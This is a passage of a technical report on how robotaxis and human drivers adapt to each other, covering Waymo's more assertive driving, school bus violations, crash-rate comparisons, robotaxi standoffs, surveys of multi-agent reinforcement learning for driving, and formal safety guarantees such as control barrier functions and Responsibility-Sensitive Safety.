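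The studies therefore mostly measure immediate reactions, shaped by what people already believed. Those beliefs can change without any experience on the road, as they did for the men who read a few lines about a cautious car. New habits could therefore spread faster than they would through encounters alone.

The field data are also older than the papers that report them. Jenness and colleagues collected theirs in 2019, and the paper that introduced Waymo's dataset appeared in 2021. Drivers in Phoenix or San Francisco have since had years to get used to robotaxis. Jenness and colleagues expect that drivers may adapt as AVs become familiar, and their method could test this. Someone could drive the same Cadillac around Phoenix, with and without its signs, and repeat the test a year later. If the difference in cut-ins between the two conditions grew, that would be much better evidence of learning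 than any single comparison. Recording number plates would also show whether the drivers who cut in were the ones who met AVs most often.

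## How operators retune robotaxis and how robotaxis treat each other

A robotaxi company can change how thousands of cars drive with a single release, whereas human drivers change their habits individually. A frozen policy doesn't adapt to improve trip times or market share, but the people who decide what the next version should do care about both.

Waymo's cars used to yield very readily, letting others go first at four-way stops and making room for drivers who needed to get round another car. By autumn 2025, people in San Francisco had noticed the cars driving more assertively. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", which "was really necessary for us to actually scale this up in San Francisco".

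Bindley's newspaper article compares the cars to a nice guy who is tired of being taken advantage of, but Ludwick's stated reason for the change is that cars become disruptive when they are too passive. That could be true even if nobody ever exploited them. The change therefore isn't evidence for Millard-Ball's prediction, although an operator whose cars kept losing games of chicken would probably make the same change.

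Waiting also becomes a bigger problem for an operator as its fleet grows, since several hundred overcautious cars can slow a district, while one annoys only a few people. In the invented merge from the first section, waiting was worth 0.8 to the AV, so merging was better if the following driver eased off more than 99.8% of the time. If the operator lowers that value to 0.6, the threshold falls to 99.6%, and the car will merge at a crash risk of up to 4 in 1,000 instead of 2 in 1,000. Waymo may not have changed a reward, because the "regular software updates" that Bindley mentions could equally mean new training data or new rules.

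The evidence of how the cars' driving has changed is mostly anecdotal. One pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had cleared its front bumper. A regular passenger said the cars now pass closer to other vehicles than a human driver would. Police in San Bruno pulled one over for an illegal U-turn. Ludwick wouldn't comment on particular incidents but described one deliberate change. A car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck will now cross a double yellow line to get around it, as a person would, because the rule against crossing the line conflicts with the rule against blocking traffic.

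The cars don't always do so. *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) describes a video from almost a year later in which 23 Waymos lined up behind a van on Brannan Street in San Francisco, apparently because of a double solid line. Copies of one policy in nearly the same position tend to make the same choice, so they are much more likely than human drivers to form a queue that long. If each of 23 people had an independent 10% chance of losing patience and driving round, all of them would stay put only about 9% of the time.

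### School buses

While people were noticing the bolder style, Waymo's cars were also driving past stopped school buses. American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta did not stay stopped for one, and in October the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation.

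The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 more cases. Five came after Waymo assured the district in a letter of 5 November that software updates were in place, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. School Bus Fleet describes one in which the student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop driving at pickup and drop-off times.

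Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company updated its software on 17 November and believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers did. In December it recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update. The violations continued, and Education Week (2026) reports a total of 23 in Austin by 23 January, when the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened its own investigation. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the board is also investigating a case from 25 March.

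Nobody has shown a link between the new assertiveness and the bus incidents, though MotorBiscuit sets the two stories side by side. Waymo attributed the incidents to a software issue that could make a car slow down or stop for a bus and then carry on. According to the NTSB, a person working remotely for Waymo had wrongly answered "No" to the car before the pass on 12 January, so that case also involved human error.

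A link is still possible, because a car that has learned to stop behind a delivery truck, reassess and go round it could misapply that skill to a school bus. But a car that failed to recognise the stop arm could do the same. To distinguish these explanations, investigators would need to know how many buses Waymo's cars met under each version of the software, and how many they passed. The count of 23 comes from cameras on the buses, and it would rise with the number of Waymos in Austin even if the software stayed the same.

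The same caution applies to an encounter on 6 November 2026, when the California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on a motorway to clear debris. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes how a Waymo edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated. The officers closed the gap, and the car fell back into line. The car may have been following a bolder policy, or may just have misread the scene.

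### Styles that the driver chooses

Waymo decides how its own fleet drives, but the maker of a privately owned car can leave part of that choice to the owner. Musk, for example, has promised that Tesla's cars will adjust to each owner's preferences.

One network can drive in several styles if it takes its reward weights as inputs, as in GIGAFLOW, though Tesla may do it another way. Other drivers can't see which style a car is set to, so they learn only how cars of that model behave overall. In the chicken game, a human driver does better by yielding if the other car goes more than 2% of the time. If 3% of identical-looking cars never yielded and the rest always did, people would eventually learn to yield to all of them. A few owners who chose the pushiest setting would then make driving easier for everyone with the same model, but there would be some collisions while other drivers were learning.

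### The crash record

The best independent evidence on Waymo's safety is a July 2026 study by Teoh and colleagues, who estimated that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% below that of human drivers. They started with 977 incidents that companies had reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024, and excluded those that weren't crashes, happened off public roads or involved a human driving the automated vehicle. Of the rest, 64 were police-reportable crashes involving driverless Waymos, which had driven about 50 million miles.

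| City | Waymo: crashes | Waymo: crashes per million miles | Human drivers: crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Waymo did 56% of its driving in Phoenix, where human drivers crash most often, while human drivers did 43% of theirs there. This difference had little effect on the comparison. Waymo had 67% fewer crashes than the roughly 192 that human drivers would have had over the same miles in each city, based on their crash rates there.

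Austin is the only city where Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers, by 3 or 4% depending on rounding. Waymo had two crashes there in 555,000 miles, and human drivers would have had 1.9. With so few crashes, Waymo's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times as high, so the result is very little evidence about whether Waymo is safer or less safe than people in Austin.

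The data also end before the reports of a bolder style, so the 68% mainly reflects the car's earlier, more polite driving. In 28 of the 64 crashes the Waymo was standing still, and in 53 it was not the striking vehicle. A more assertive car may spend less time stopped in awkward places, where others run into it, but enter more gaps that turn out to be too small. The total number of crashes could stay the same while the share that Waymo causes goes up. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64, and a repeat of the study on newer data should track that share.

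Waymo's own more recent figures show no sign of an increase in the worst crashes. Bindley reported in December 2025 that the cars had driven 100 million driverless miles with 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. By November 2026 the figure was 95% over 271 million miles, according to *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026). If both figures used the same human benchmark, the serious-injury crash rate over the miles in between was about 97% lower than that of human drivers. Those miles include most of the driving in the new style, but they also include new cities, and serious injuries are too rare to reveal a moderate rise in minor collisions.

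We can't make such a comparison for Waymo's competitors. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage.

### When robotaxis meet

In October 2026 a Waymo, a Tesla Cybercab and a robotaxi from Amazon's Zoox got stuck on a narrow street in Austin with cars parked along both sides. According to 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), which relies on the account of the person filming, the Waymo and the Zoox met coming from opposite directions. The Waymo kept inching forward, while the Cybercab reversed to make room, came forward and reversed again without breaking the deadlock. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, calls it the first three-way showdown on film, after several between two cars.

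凤凰网 blames the lack of any way for the companies' cars to communicate, but it quotes none of the companies, so what follows is inference.

The likeliest mechanism is that each policy waits for the other, or that both move and then both back off. Suppose two cars face each other across a gap that only one can use. At each try, car 1 goes with probability $a$ and car 2 with probability $b$, and if both go they stop short and start again. The tie breaks when exactly one of them goes, which happens with probability

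$$a(1-b) + b(1-a)$$

| Car 1 goes | Car 2 goes | Chance that a try breaks the tie | Average number of tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 3.9% | 26 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 2 |
| 98% | 98% | 3.9% | 26 |
| 2% | 98% | 96% | 1 |

Two very assertive cars take as long to settle who goes first as two very timid ones, while an assertive car and a timid one settle it almost at once. An operator that makes its fleet more assertive therefore gets its cars through faster, unless its competitors all do the same, in which case the standoffs return. This makes the choice of driving style a game of chicken between companies, in which each would rather be the assertive one.

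This explains only part of what happened in Austin. The person filming said one car was pressing forward and another was trying to give way, which should have resolved the conflict if there were only two cars. With three, a car can back up only if the space behind it is free, and it may move out of one car's way and into another's.

Other filmed standoffs had different causes, or none that anyone has established:

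- On 3 November 2026 a Cybercab in Austin ended up between two Waymos. Its passenger said that one Waymo had turned right into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with the Cybercab, while the other came up behind. As Alvarez tells it, this began with a plain driving error, and the Cybercab then had nowhere to go.
- In a San Francisco dead end in December 2025, two Waymos blocked the way for a third. KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds* quotes the company's explanation that the two had made "minor contact at low speed" during a multi-point turn.
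- In a video posted in May 2026, two Waymos sat at a traffic light through ten green phases while the driver behind them called 911. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* gives no cause, and nothing shows that one car was waiting for the other.

According to Waymo's statement, two cars touched in the San Francisco case, and cars should stop after a collision. An outside expert quoted in California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* attributes the stop to rigid rules and too much caution, where people would have used eye contact and body language. That is a reasonable explanation of why AVs might freeze when they meet, but it may not apply to this case.

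Robotaxis that share a policy can still collide. Teoh and colleagues mention two minor sideswipes between Cruise robotaxis in the spring of 2023, before the company closed its robotaxi service. Cars from different companies have a further disadvantage because their policies have probably never trained together, so they have had no chance to settle on a common convention.

The videos show that robotaxis can block each other, but not how often they do. People film standoffs because they are funny, and rarely post clips of robotaxis passing each other normally. 凤凰网 puts Waymo's Austin fleet at about 250 cars. If each met another company's robotaxi twice a day, there would be 7,000 meetings in a fortnight, compared with two filmed standoffs in roughly that time. The real rate of standoffs could be far higher, since most streets have no bystander ready to film one. Federal crash reports won't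 settle the question either, because a standoff in which the cars never touch isn't a crash.

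## What reviews of reinforcement learning for driving and robotics report

Academic researchers have rarely studied encounters like the one in Austin, between cars that probably never trained together. Recent reviews make this fairly clear, although none was designed to measure it.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) is the review closest to everyday driving. It covers motion planning, which decides where the car goes next, and cites more than 220 works. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Donatus, Ter and colleagues, 2025) covers traffic lights, deliveries and ride-hailing fleets as well as cars. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) covers agents that must respect safety limits while they collect reward. Hu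 and colleagues sort multi-agent methods by the assumptions each one makes. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2024), the oldest of the five, is now most useful as a record of the field before self-play reached its present scale.

| Review | How it sorts the work | What it says about agents with their own goals |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | by driving task, from lane keeping to merging, parking and racing | most studies train one car and treat everyone else as its environment |
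| Donatus and colleagues | by how agents coordinate and which type of algorithm they use | studies differ in what they assume about rewards and interactions |
| Kushwaha and colleagues | by how a method enforces safety limits | most multi-agent work is cooperative |
| Hu and colleagues | by which assumption changes, and when | a method that suits one reward structure may not suit another |
| Zhang and colleagues | by training scheme, social preference and safety | purely selfish learners may crash or block each other |

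These reviews mostly cover work selected by experts. Hu and colleagues chose well-cited and representative work from leading venues, mainly since 2017. Zhang and colleagues went through more than 200 publications, programs and code bases, and took their examples from the most influential conferences and journals. Li and colleagues searched the Web of Science database to chart the field's growth, but they say they left out some impressive papers for lack of space. Reviews that select papers by reputation describe mainstream research well, but they are poor evidence that nobody has tried something, because work on a new question has few citations at first.

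### Other drivers as part of the environment

Li and colleagues report that in most of the driving studies, the test car is the only learner, and other vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signals are part of its environment. In the notation of the first section, the set of agents $N$ has one member. The behaviour of everyone else, $\pi_{-i}$, is included in the transition probabilities, which training treats as fixed. The driver behind the gap may or may not brake, but has no reward $r_j$ and does not learn from the encounter.

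Li and colleagues describe five things that driving rewards usually measure: finishing the task, safety, efficiency, comfort and obeying traffic rules. Delay to other drivers isn't among them, though the authors mention effects on surrounding traffic once, in a longer list of things a designer might measure. A car that forces three drivers to brake can therefore score as well as one that merges without disrupting traffic, as long as no car comes too close.

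Even where several cars learn together, they usually cooperate. One practical reason, according to Kushwaha and colleagues, is that the mathematics is most tractable when all the agents form a team or when there are exactly two and one's gain is the other's loss, neither of which describes merging.

Training agents as a team with a shared reward makes sense when one operator runs them all, as with the robots in a warehouse or a city's traffic lights. Zhang and colleagues describe PRIMAL2, a warehouse system in which each robot sees a small grid around itself that marks the other robots and their destinations. This helps the robots avoid deadlock in crowded corridors. Robotaxis from rival companies don't have this kind of information about each other's plans.

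Zhang and colleagues apply the team approach to public roads. In their view, the designer should raise the total efficiency of traffic, and self-centred driving is a fault to correct. One of their main examples, Coordinated Policy Optimization (CoPO), combines each car's reward with the average reward of its neighbours, using the same sine and cosine weights as social value orientation. Training then adjusts the angle that sets these weights to maximise the total reward of all the cars. This works in a simulator, where one program trains up to 40 vehicles. On a road, each company would have to accept an angle that is best for everyone, even though the selfish AVs in the Ingolstadt simulation did better than the social ones.

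### What the tables show

None of the reviews counts how many studies give every vehicle the same reward or how many surround the learner with scripted traffic, but their tables allow some rough counts.

| What the table lists | Count |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks with a cooperative objective (Hu and colleagues) | 22 of 46 |
| Families of multi-agent methods well suited to cooperative tasks (Hu and colleagues) | 7 of 9 |
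| Families well suited to competitive tasks (Hu and colleagues) | 3 of 9 |
| Multi-agent driving and transport works with centralised training (Zhang and colleagues) | 7 of 18 |
| Safe-RL methods that model the agents as players in a game (Kushwaha and colleagues) | 1 of 12 |

Almost half the benchmarks therefore include no conflict between agents' objectives. Of the rest, 23 have mixed objectives and one, a poker test, is competitive. Mixed objectives are more common among the road simulators. Hu and colleagues class SUMO, MetaDrive and SMARTS as mixed and only CityFlow as cooperative. But researchers can still give every agent the same reward in a simulator that allows different ones.

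"Mixed" also has a narrower meaning here than in the mixed-motive games of earlier sections. Hu and colleagues define a mixed task as one where teammates share a reward and the teams play a zero-sum game against each other, as in football. Two strangers at a merge aren't on teams, and one driver's gain isn't the other's loss. Their situation looks more like what the review calls a collaborative task, where agents have similar but separate rewards, but the list of benchmarks doesn't use that label. Some of the 23 may therefore involve a kind of conflict that drivers rarely face.

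The review's table and text are inconsistent about how many families of methods suit competitive tasks. The table gives three families full marks, including independent learning and methods that train with a shared evaluator. According to the text, independent learners can handle such tasks only in restricted forms, methods with centralised training are "fundamentally misaligned" with them, and only model-based methods, which learn to predict what will happen and plan with those predictions, are a natural fit.

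The count of seven centrally trained works is a rough proxy for how many use shared rewards. In the usual form of central training, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, a global reward measures the whole system's performance and the algorithm divides the credit among the agents. But some centrally trained agents have separate rewards, and some decentralised ones, such as CoPO's cars, are also rewarded when their neighbours do well. The table lists the simulator, the number of agents and the type of vehicle model, but not the reward.

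Five of the 12 entries in Kushwaha and colleagues' table on safe RL deal with several agents, and two of those five describe the same paper. In the only game-based entry, one vehicle leads and the others respond.

The evidence is enough to say that most driving studies have a single learning car and that most multi-agent safety research involves cooperation, but not to give percentages. Calculating those would require going back to the original papers and recording each vehicle's reward, whether the other vehicles learn, and whether any vehicle's goal changes.

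### Unfamiliar partners and changing goals

Hu and colleagues come closest to this report's question when they discuss zero-shot coordination, in which an agent has to work with partners it has never trained with. They give autonomous driving as an example. One method, Other-Play, shuffles options that are equivalent in the task so that a team can't come to rely on an arbitrary habit, such as always going left. The two leading tests are Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own, and Overcooked, in which cooks share a kitchen. Both are cooperative, so the partner may have strange habits but always wants the same thing as the agent being tested, unlike a driver competing for the same gap in traffic.

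The review also offers a useful way to say what kind of adapting a test allows. It distinguishes four levels:

- The policy runs unchanged, with no data from the new situation.
- The policy stays fixed but receives extra information, such as what its partner has done so far.
- The policy trains further in the new situation.
- The developer trains a new policy from scratch.

BehaviorBench tested the first level, because it put frozen policies among unfamiliar drivers. An AV works at the second level if it estimates how selfish the next driver is. A company that retrains its cars after watching them for six months works at the third or fourth level, and success there is weak evidence of how well the old version performed in the meantime.

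Reviews discuss changing goals less than changing partners. A curriculum, in which agents face a series of tasks, would be a natural way to study changing goals. However, Hu and colleagues recommend keeping a curriculum's objectives consistent, for example always cooperative, so that agents can build up skills. This is sensible advice for teaching agents, but a curriculum designed this way doesn't show how they respond when incentives change, such as when a delivery firm starts paying per parcel. Elsewhere, Hu and colleagues do call for environments in which researchers can vary the reward structure while holding other things fixed.

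Li and colleagues describe several ways to update a driving policy after initial training. In one, the policy learns the preferences of the person in the car whenever that person takes over. A second mechanism keeps this learning from overwriting the policy's basic driving skills. Other methods adapt the policy to new roads, weather or tasks. The review describes no method that adapts the policy when surrounding drivers have learned how the car behaves.

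The review does include a kind of opponent. In robust RL, a second agent trains to disrupt the first in a zero-sum game. In the review's most fully explained example, this adversary distorts what the car observes, which is good preparation for a faulty sensor. But commuters who close the gap to save four seconds aren't trying to make the AV fail, and may stop as soon as it no longer benefits them.

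### Problems that the reviews share

All five reviews use the term non-stationarity, but for two different problems. Zhang and colleagues mostly use it for a problem during training. Agents that learn at the same time make each other's stored experience out of date, so some researchers give old experience less weight. Kushwaha and colleagues also use it for changes after deployment, when a fleet encounters new kinds of vehicle or new traffic rules. A car must then detect that its policy has become unsafe and correct it before anyone gets hurt. Solving the training problem doesn't give the car this ability, and Kushwaha and colleagues report that safe RL under such changes "has seen little study".

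Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which agent earned a shared reward. Zhang and colleagues warn of lazy agents, which do nothing useful but still collect the team's reward. Kushwaha and colleagues raise the same question about blame. One possible answer is to penalize each agent for the risk it adds, much like the routing models that simulated a day with and without a car. But if two cars move into the same gap from opposite sides and collide, removing either one would have prevented the crash, so the rule penalizes each car for the whole crash and counts it twice. That may still deter both drivers, but it doesn't determine which one should have waited.

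Scaling is hard partly because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of cars. If each car chooses among three actions, two cars have nine joint actions and 20 cars have about 3.5 billion. Independent learning avoids this growth because each car learns separately. In Hu and colleagues' table, it is also the only family of methods that fully suits mixed tasks, training without a central computer, and agents that act at different times, all of which driving on public roads involves. However, non-stationarity is one of independent learning's common weaknesses.

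The experiments with the most agents are the least like driving. Of the 18 works in Zhang and colleagues' table, five simulated vehicles moving on a grid, and the maximum number of agents in each ranged from 64 to 2,048. Seven used a fuller road simulator, and four of those had no more than four agents.

Zhang and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Donatus and colleagues all raise concerns about transfer from simulation to the real world. The 2024 survey attributes the problem mainly to simulated sensors that are too perfect, delays that simulators leave out, and collisions that are hard to model, though it also mentions unpredictable road users. Of the 18 works it covers, six included a real-world experiment and seven used the fuller road simulators, but none did both. The survey reports that most real-world tests in this field take place on small, simplified platforms, such as a factory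 mock-up.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that learned safety limits can't yet guarantee complete safety on real roads, because nobody can sample every dangerous situation. Kushwaha and colleagues describe learning to avoid collisions while each car pursues its own objective as "largely open". Taken literally, this overstates the gap, because GIGAFLOW's simulated drivers each had their own destination and reward weights and rarely collided with one another. The description is fair if it means learning to avoid collisions with a safety guarantee, or among cars from different manufacturers, which is one of the review's examples.

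Agreement among the reviews is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent reviews would be, because researchers who read each other's work tend to list the same problems. Five of the ten people who wrote the 2024 survey had also worked on a review of safe RL that Li et al. and Kushwaha et al. both cite.

### What has changed since 2024

Zhang and colleagues saw the field moving from centralised training on grids towards decentralised training with richer observations. Their table supports half of this. Three of the five works from 2019 and 2020 used grids, against one of the seven from 2023 and 2024. But the centralised share hardly moved, from two in five to three in seven. (These are hand-picked works, so neither change says much about the whole field.)

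Scale has changed far more. The survey's fuller road simulators had at most 40 vehicles, whereas each of GIGAFLOW's many parallel worlds had up to 150 road users. Software probably did not hold researchers back, since 14 of the 20 simulators in the 2024 survey already supported several learning agents.

Li and colleagues report that CarPlanner was the first RL-trained planner to beat the best imitation-based and rule-based planners on nuPlan. Some researchers now start with a large model that has already learned to drive from recordings. They have it propose several trajectories for the same scene, score them, and train the model to make the better ones more likely. Others train inside a world model, a network that predicts how a traffic scene will develop. A world model may give the surrounding drivers more realistic reactions than a hand-written rule does, but it learns those reactions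 from past recordings, so its drivers will treat an AV as people did when the recordings were made.

These methods make a single car much more capable, but they don't by themselves give other drivers a reason to change. Li and colleagues list continuing adaptation after release among the open problems, and warn that simply retraining on new data can make a car lose old skills or become less safe. They want tests that measure how well a policy learns something new and how much it retains. A test for the ramp would also need to measure what the drivers around the car have learned since the last version.

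### Questions that reviews leave open

A review can't rank methods that researchers tested on different simulators, against different traffic and with different definitions of a collision. Even using the same simulator and dataset isn't enough to make results comparable. BehaviorBench and Cornelisse and colleagues' study shared both, yet reported very different collision rates for plain self-play. Donatus and colleagues complain of inconsistent evaluation standards across transport research.

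The reviews disagree about what the simulators can do. Kushwaha and colleagues list Highway-env, a popular motorway simulator, as single-agent, while Zhang and colleagues list it as supporting several learners and describe studies that used it that way. A reader's idea of how much multi-agent testing is possible would depend on which table they relied on.

A survey of publications also cannot show how companies train the cars already on the road. Waymo may or may not have tested its cars against simulated drivers that learn to cut in front of them. Academic practice is weak evidence either way, because a robotaxi operator has years of recordings of how people behave around its cars and a commercial reason to study them.

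## Mathematical safety guarantees and what they assume about others

Nobody can sample every dangerous situation, but a proof can cover the unsampled ones. In traffic, a proof depends on assumptions about what other road users will do. Some describe what a car can physically do. Others describe what its driver is usually willing to do, and only these can fail because drivers learn to behave differently.

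### Limits on average cost

In a constrained Markov game, each agent has a cost as well as a reward. The cost might be 1 for every near miss and 0 otherwise. Agent $i$ looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi_i}\ J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J^c_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \le d_i$$

where $J^c_i$ is the agent's expected total cost and $d_i$ is its limit. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a narrower version in which every agent has its own limit but all of them share one reward.

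The usual way to train such a policy is to turn the limit into a price. Training maximises $J_i - \lambda(J^c_i - d_i)$, where the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is what the agent pays for each unit of cost. The price then changes as well:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J^c_i - d_i)\big)$$

Suppose the limit is one near miss per 1,000 merges, the policy currently has three, and the step size $\alpha$ is 500. Then $\lambda$ rises by $500 \times 0.002 = 1$, and in the next round each near miss reduces the policy's reward by one more point. If the rate then drops below the limit, to 0.5 per 1,000, $\lambda$ falls by 0.25. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) note in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that in practice such methods tend to swing back and forth and break the limit.

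Even a policy that settles exactly on the limit meets it only on average. An AV that has a near miss with 10% of impatient drivers and with nobody else still satisfies the limit if only 1% of drivers are impatient, because it has one near miss per 1,000 merges. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that the best policy under several such limits may have to randomise. For example, an AV could merge aggressively on some days and cautiously on others so that it meets the limits on average.

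The average also covers only the drivers in training. If people learn that the AV backs off, and the share of impatient drivers grows from 1% to 5%, the rate rises to five near misses per 1,000 merges. The multiplier can't correct this because it changes only while the policy is training. An agent in a game can therefore exceed its own limit without changing its behavior. Zhu and colleagues found that even when all the agents cooperate, policies trained to respect safety limits can be made to violate them.

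### Filters that check every action

A stricter requirement is that the cost stay under its limit at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues report that such limits are hard to meet through learning, and that engineers often enforce them from outside the policy with a safety filter, a component that overrides actions that could lead to an unsafe state.

Take an AV travelling at speed $v$ towards a stationary car $d$ metres ahead. If it can brake at $b$, it needs $v^2/2b$ metres to stop, so its spare distance is

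$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

A control barrier function is a function like this one, which is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter allows only accelerations $a$ that keep $h$ from shrinking too fast, $dh/dt \ge -\kappa h$. Here that works out as

$$a \le b\left(\frac{\kappa h}{v} - 1\right)$$

With $v = 20$ m/s, $b = 4$ m/s² and $\kappa = 1$ per second, the limits are:

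| Distance to the stationary car | Spare distance | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 50 m | +6 m/s² |
| 70 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 60 m | 10 m | −2 m/s² |
| 50 m | 0 m | −4 m/s² |

At 100 m the filter doesn't change the policy's action, since few cars can accelerate hard enough at this speed to exceed the filter's limit. At 70 m it prevents the car from speeding up, and at 50 m it requires full braking. Full braking keeps $h$ at zero, so a car that starts with $h \ge 0$ and can always brake at 4 m/s² never hits the obstacle, whatever action the policy outputs.

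Reachability analysis works backwards from collisions to find every state in which the AV can no longer avoid one. In this example those are the states with $h < 0$, so both methods give the same boundary. A filter based on reachability can leave the policy's actions unchanged until the AV reaches the boundary and then brake hard, while the barrier function starts braking earlier and more gently.

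When the other car moves, the calculation becomes a zero-sum game:

$$V(s) = \max_{u}\ \min_{w}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(s_t)$$

Here $\ell$ is the distance between the cars, $u$ is how the AV responds, and $w$ is whatever the other driver might do. If $V(s)$ is positive, the AV can keep the cars apart even if the other driver tries to cause a collision. The filter blocks any action that leads to a state where $V$ is not positive.

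Some of the applications that Kushwaha and colleagues describe have no opponent that changes its behavior after repeated encounters. Researchers have used reachability to keep drones between a minimum and a maximum altitude, and barrier functions to keep robots within the limits of their motors. These successes therefore provide little evidence about how well the methods would work in traffic.

### What it costs to assume the worst

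The guarantee holds for everything the calculation assumes the other driver might do. For a car following at 20 m/s and braking at 4 m/s², with no reaction time, the safe distance is 25 m if the car in front can brake at 8 m/s² at most, and 50 m if it might stop instantly.

Merging is much more sensitive to what the AV assumes about the other driver. Suppose the AV moves over at the same speed as the driver behind the gap and then holds that speed. If the driver speeds up at 2 m/s² for five seconds, they get 25 m closer to the AV. If the AV may assume that the driver will speed up for at most one second and then brake at 4 m/s², they get at most 1.5 m closer. In crawling traffic with little more than a car's length between bumpers, an AV that needs 25 m behind it will stay on the ramp.

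In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, describe a car with others in front, behind and on both sides. Nothing the car does can stop the others from driving into it. They write that forbidding this position "amounts to staying in the parking lot", because a car can end up in it on any motorway with more than two lanes.

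A good filter also prevents the AV from deterring people. In the chicken game, an AV had to go more than 2% of the time to teach others to yield. An AV with a filter never goes once the other driver has committed to going, because the filter overrides even an assertive policy in that situation. Anyone who learns when the filter takes over can rely on it to keep the AV from going.

Several recent papers try to reduce the drawbacks of cautious systems. In *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios*, Rahmani, Körpe and colleagues (2026) combined RL with model predictive control (MPC), a planner that repeatedly optimises the next few moves and carries out the first. At every step, the policy chooses a target speed and the planner works out the steering and acceleration. If a collision looks close, a braking profile replaces the target speed. Earlier researchers had switched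 off this kind of protection during training, but Rahmani and colleagues kept it on, so the policy learned to drive with it.

They ran 3,000 simulated junction crossings with each controller, in light, moderate and heavy traffic. They then tried the same controllers on motorway merges without retraining the RL policies:

| Controller | Junction: collided | Junction: timed out or left the road | Merge with four other cars: collided |
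|---|---|---|---|
| MPC with RL | 18.2% | 0.2% | 16.7% |
| MPC alone | 23.1% | 0.3% | 12.2% |
| RL alone (PPO) | 24.7% | 5.1% | 0% (always left the road) |

The coupled controller had 21% fewer collisions at the junction than the planner alone. Nearly all of the improvement came from fewer collisions. The experiment is weak evidence about excess caution, because the planner alone almost never ran out of time and so had little of it to remove. The paper also doesn't report how long successful crossings took. In the hard merge, the learned speeds made the results worse.

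The collision rates are high partly because the other cars did not try to avoid collisions, and some collisions were unavoidable. Still, this controller has no safety guarantee. It predicts that every other vehicle will hold its speed and direction, and its collision avoidance adjusts a target speed instead of ruling out unsafe paths.

Hazra and colleagues address excess caution in training itself. Many methods that use penalties apply them only once a policy has exceeded its cost limit. Rewarding a policy for staying below the limit would help, but if the reward keeps growing the further below it stays, a robot may become too cautious ever to reach its goal. They therefore use a reward that levels off. If $x$ is the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, the penalty is

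$$P(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ \alpha\,(e^{x/\alpha} - 1) & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a policy gains 0.63 by staying one unit under the limit and only 0.95 by staying three units under, so widening the margin further adds little. This should suit an AV that tends to freeze. But the limit is still on expected cost, and the method does not account for how other agents learn.

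### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed a compromise called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). An AV should be ready for the worst that others can *reasonably* do, and should never be the cause of a crash. They base it on the duty of care in tort law and on five rules:

1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something others give, never something to take.
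4. Be careful where you can't see far.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, the smallest safe distance between the front of the rear car and the back of the one ahead is

$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}} \,\right]_+$$

- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
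- $\rho$ is the rear car's response time.
- $a_{\text{accel}}$ is the most that the rear car might accelerate before it responds.
- $b_{\min}$ is the least that the rear car will brake once it does respond.
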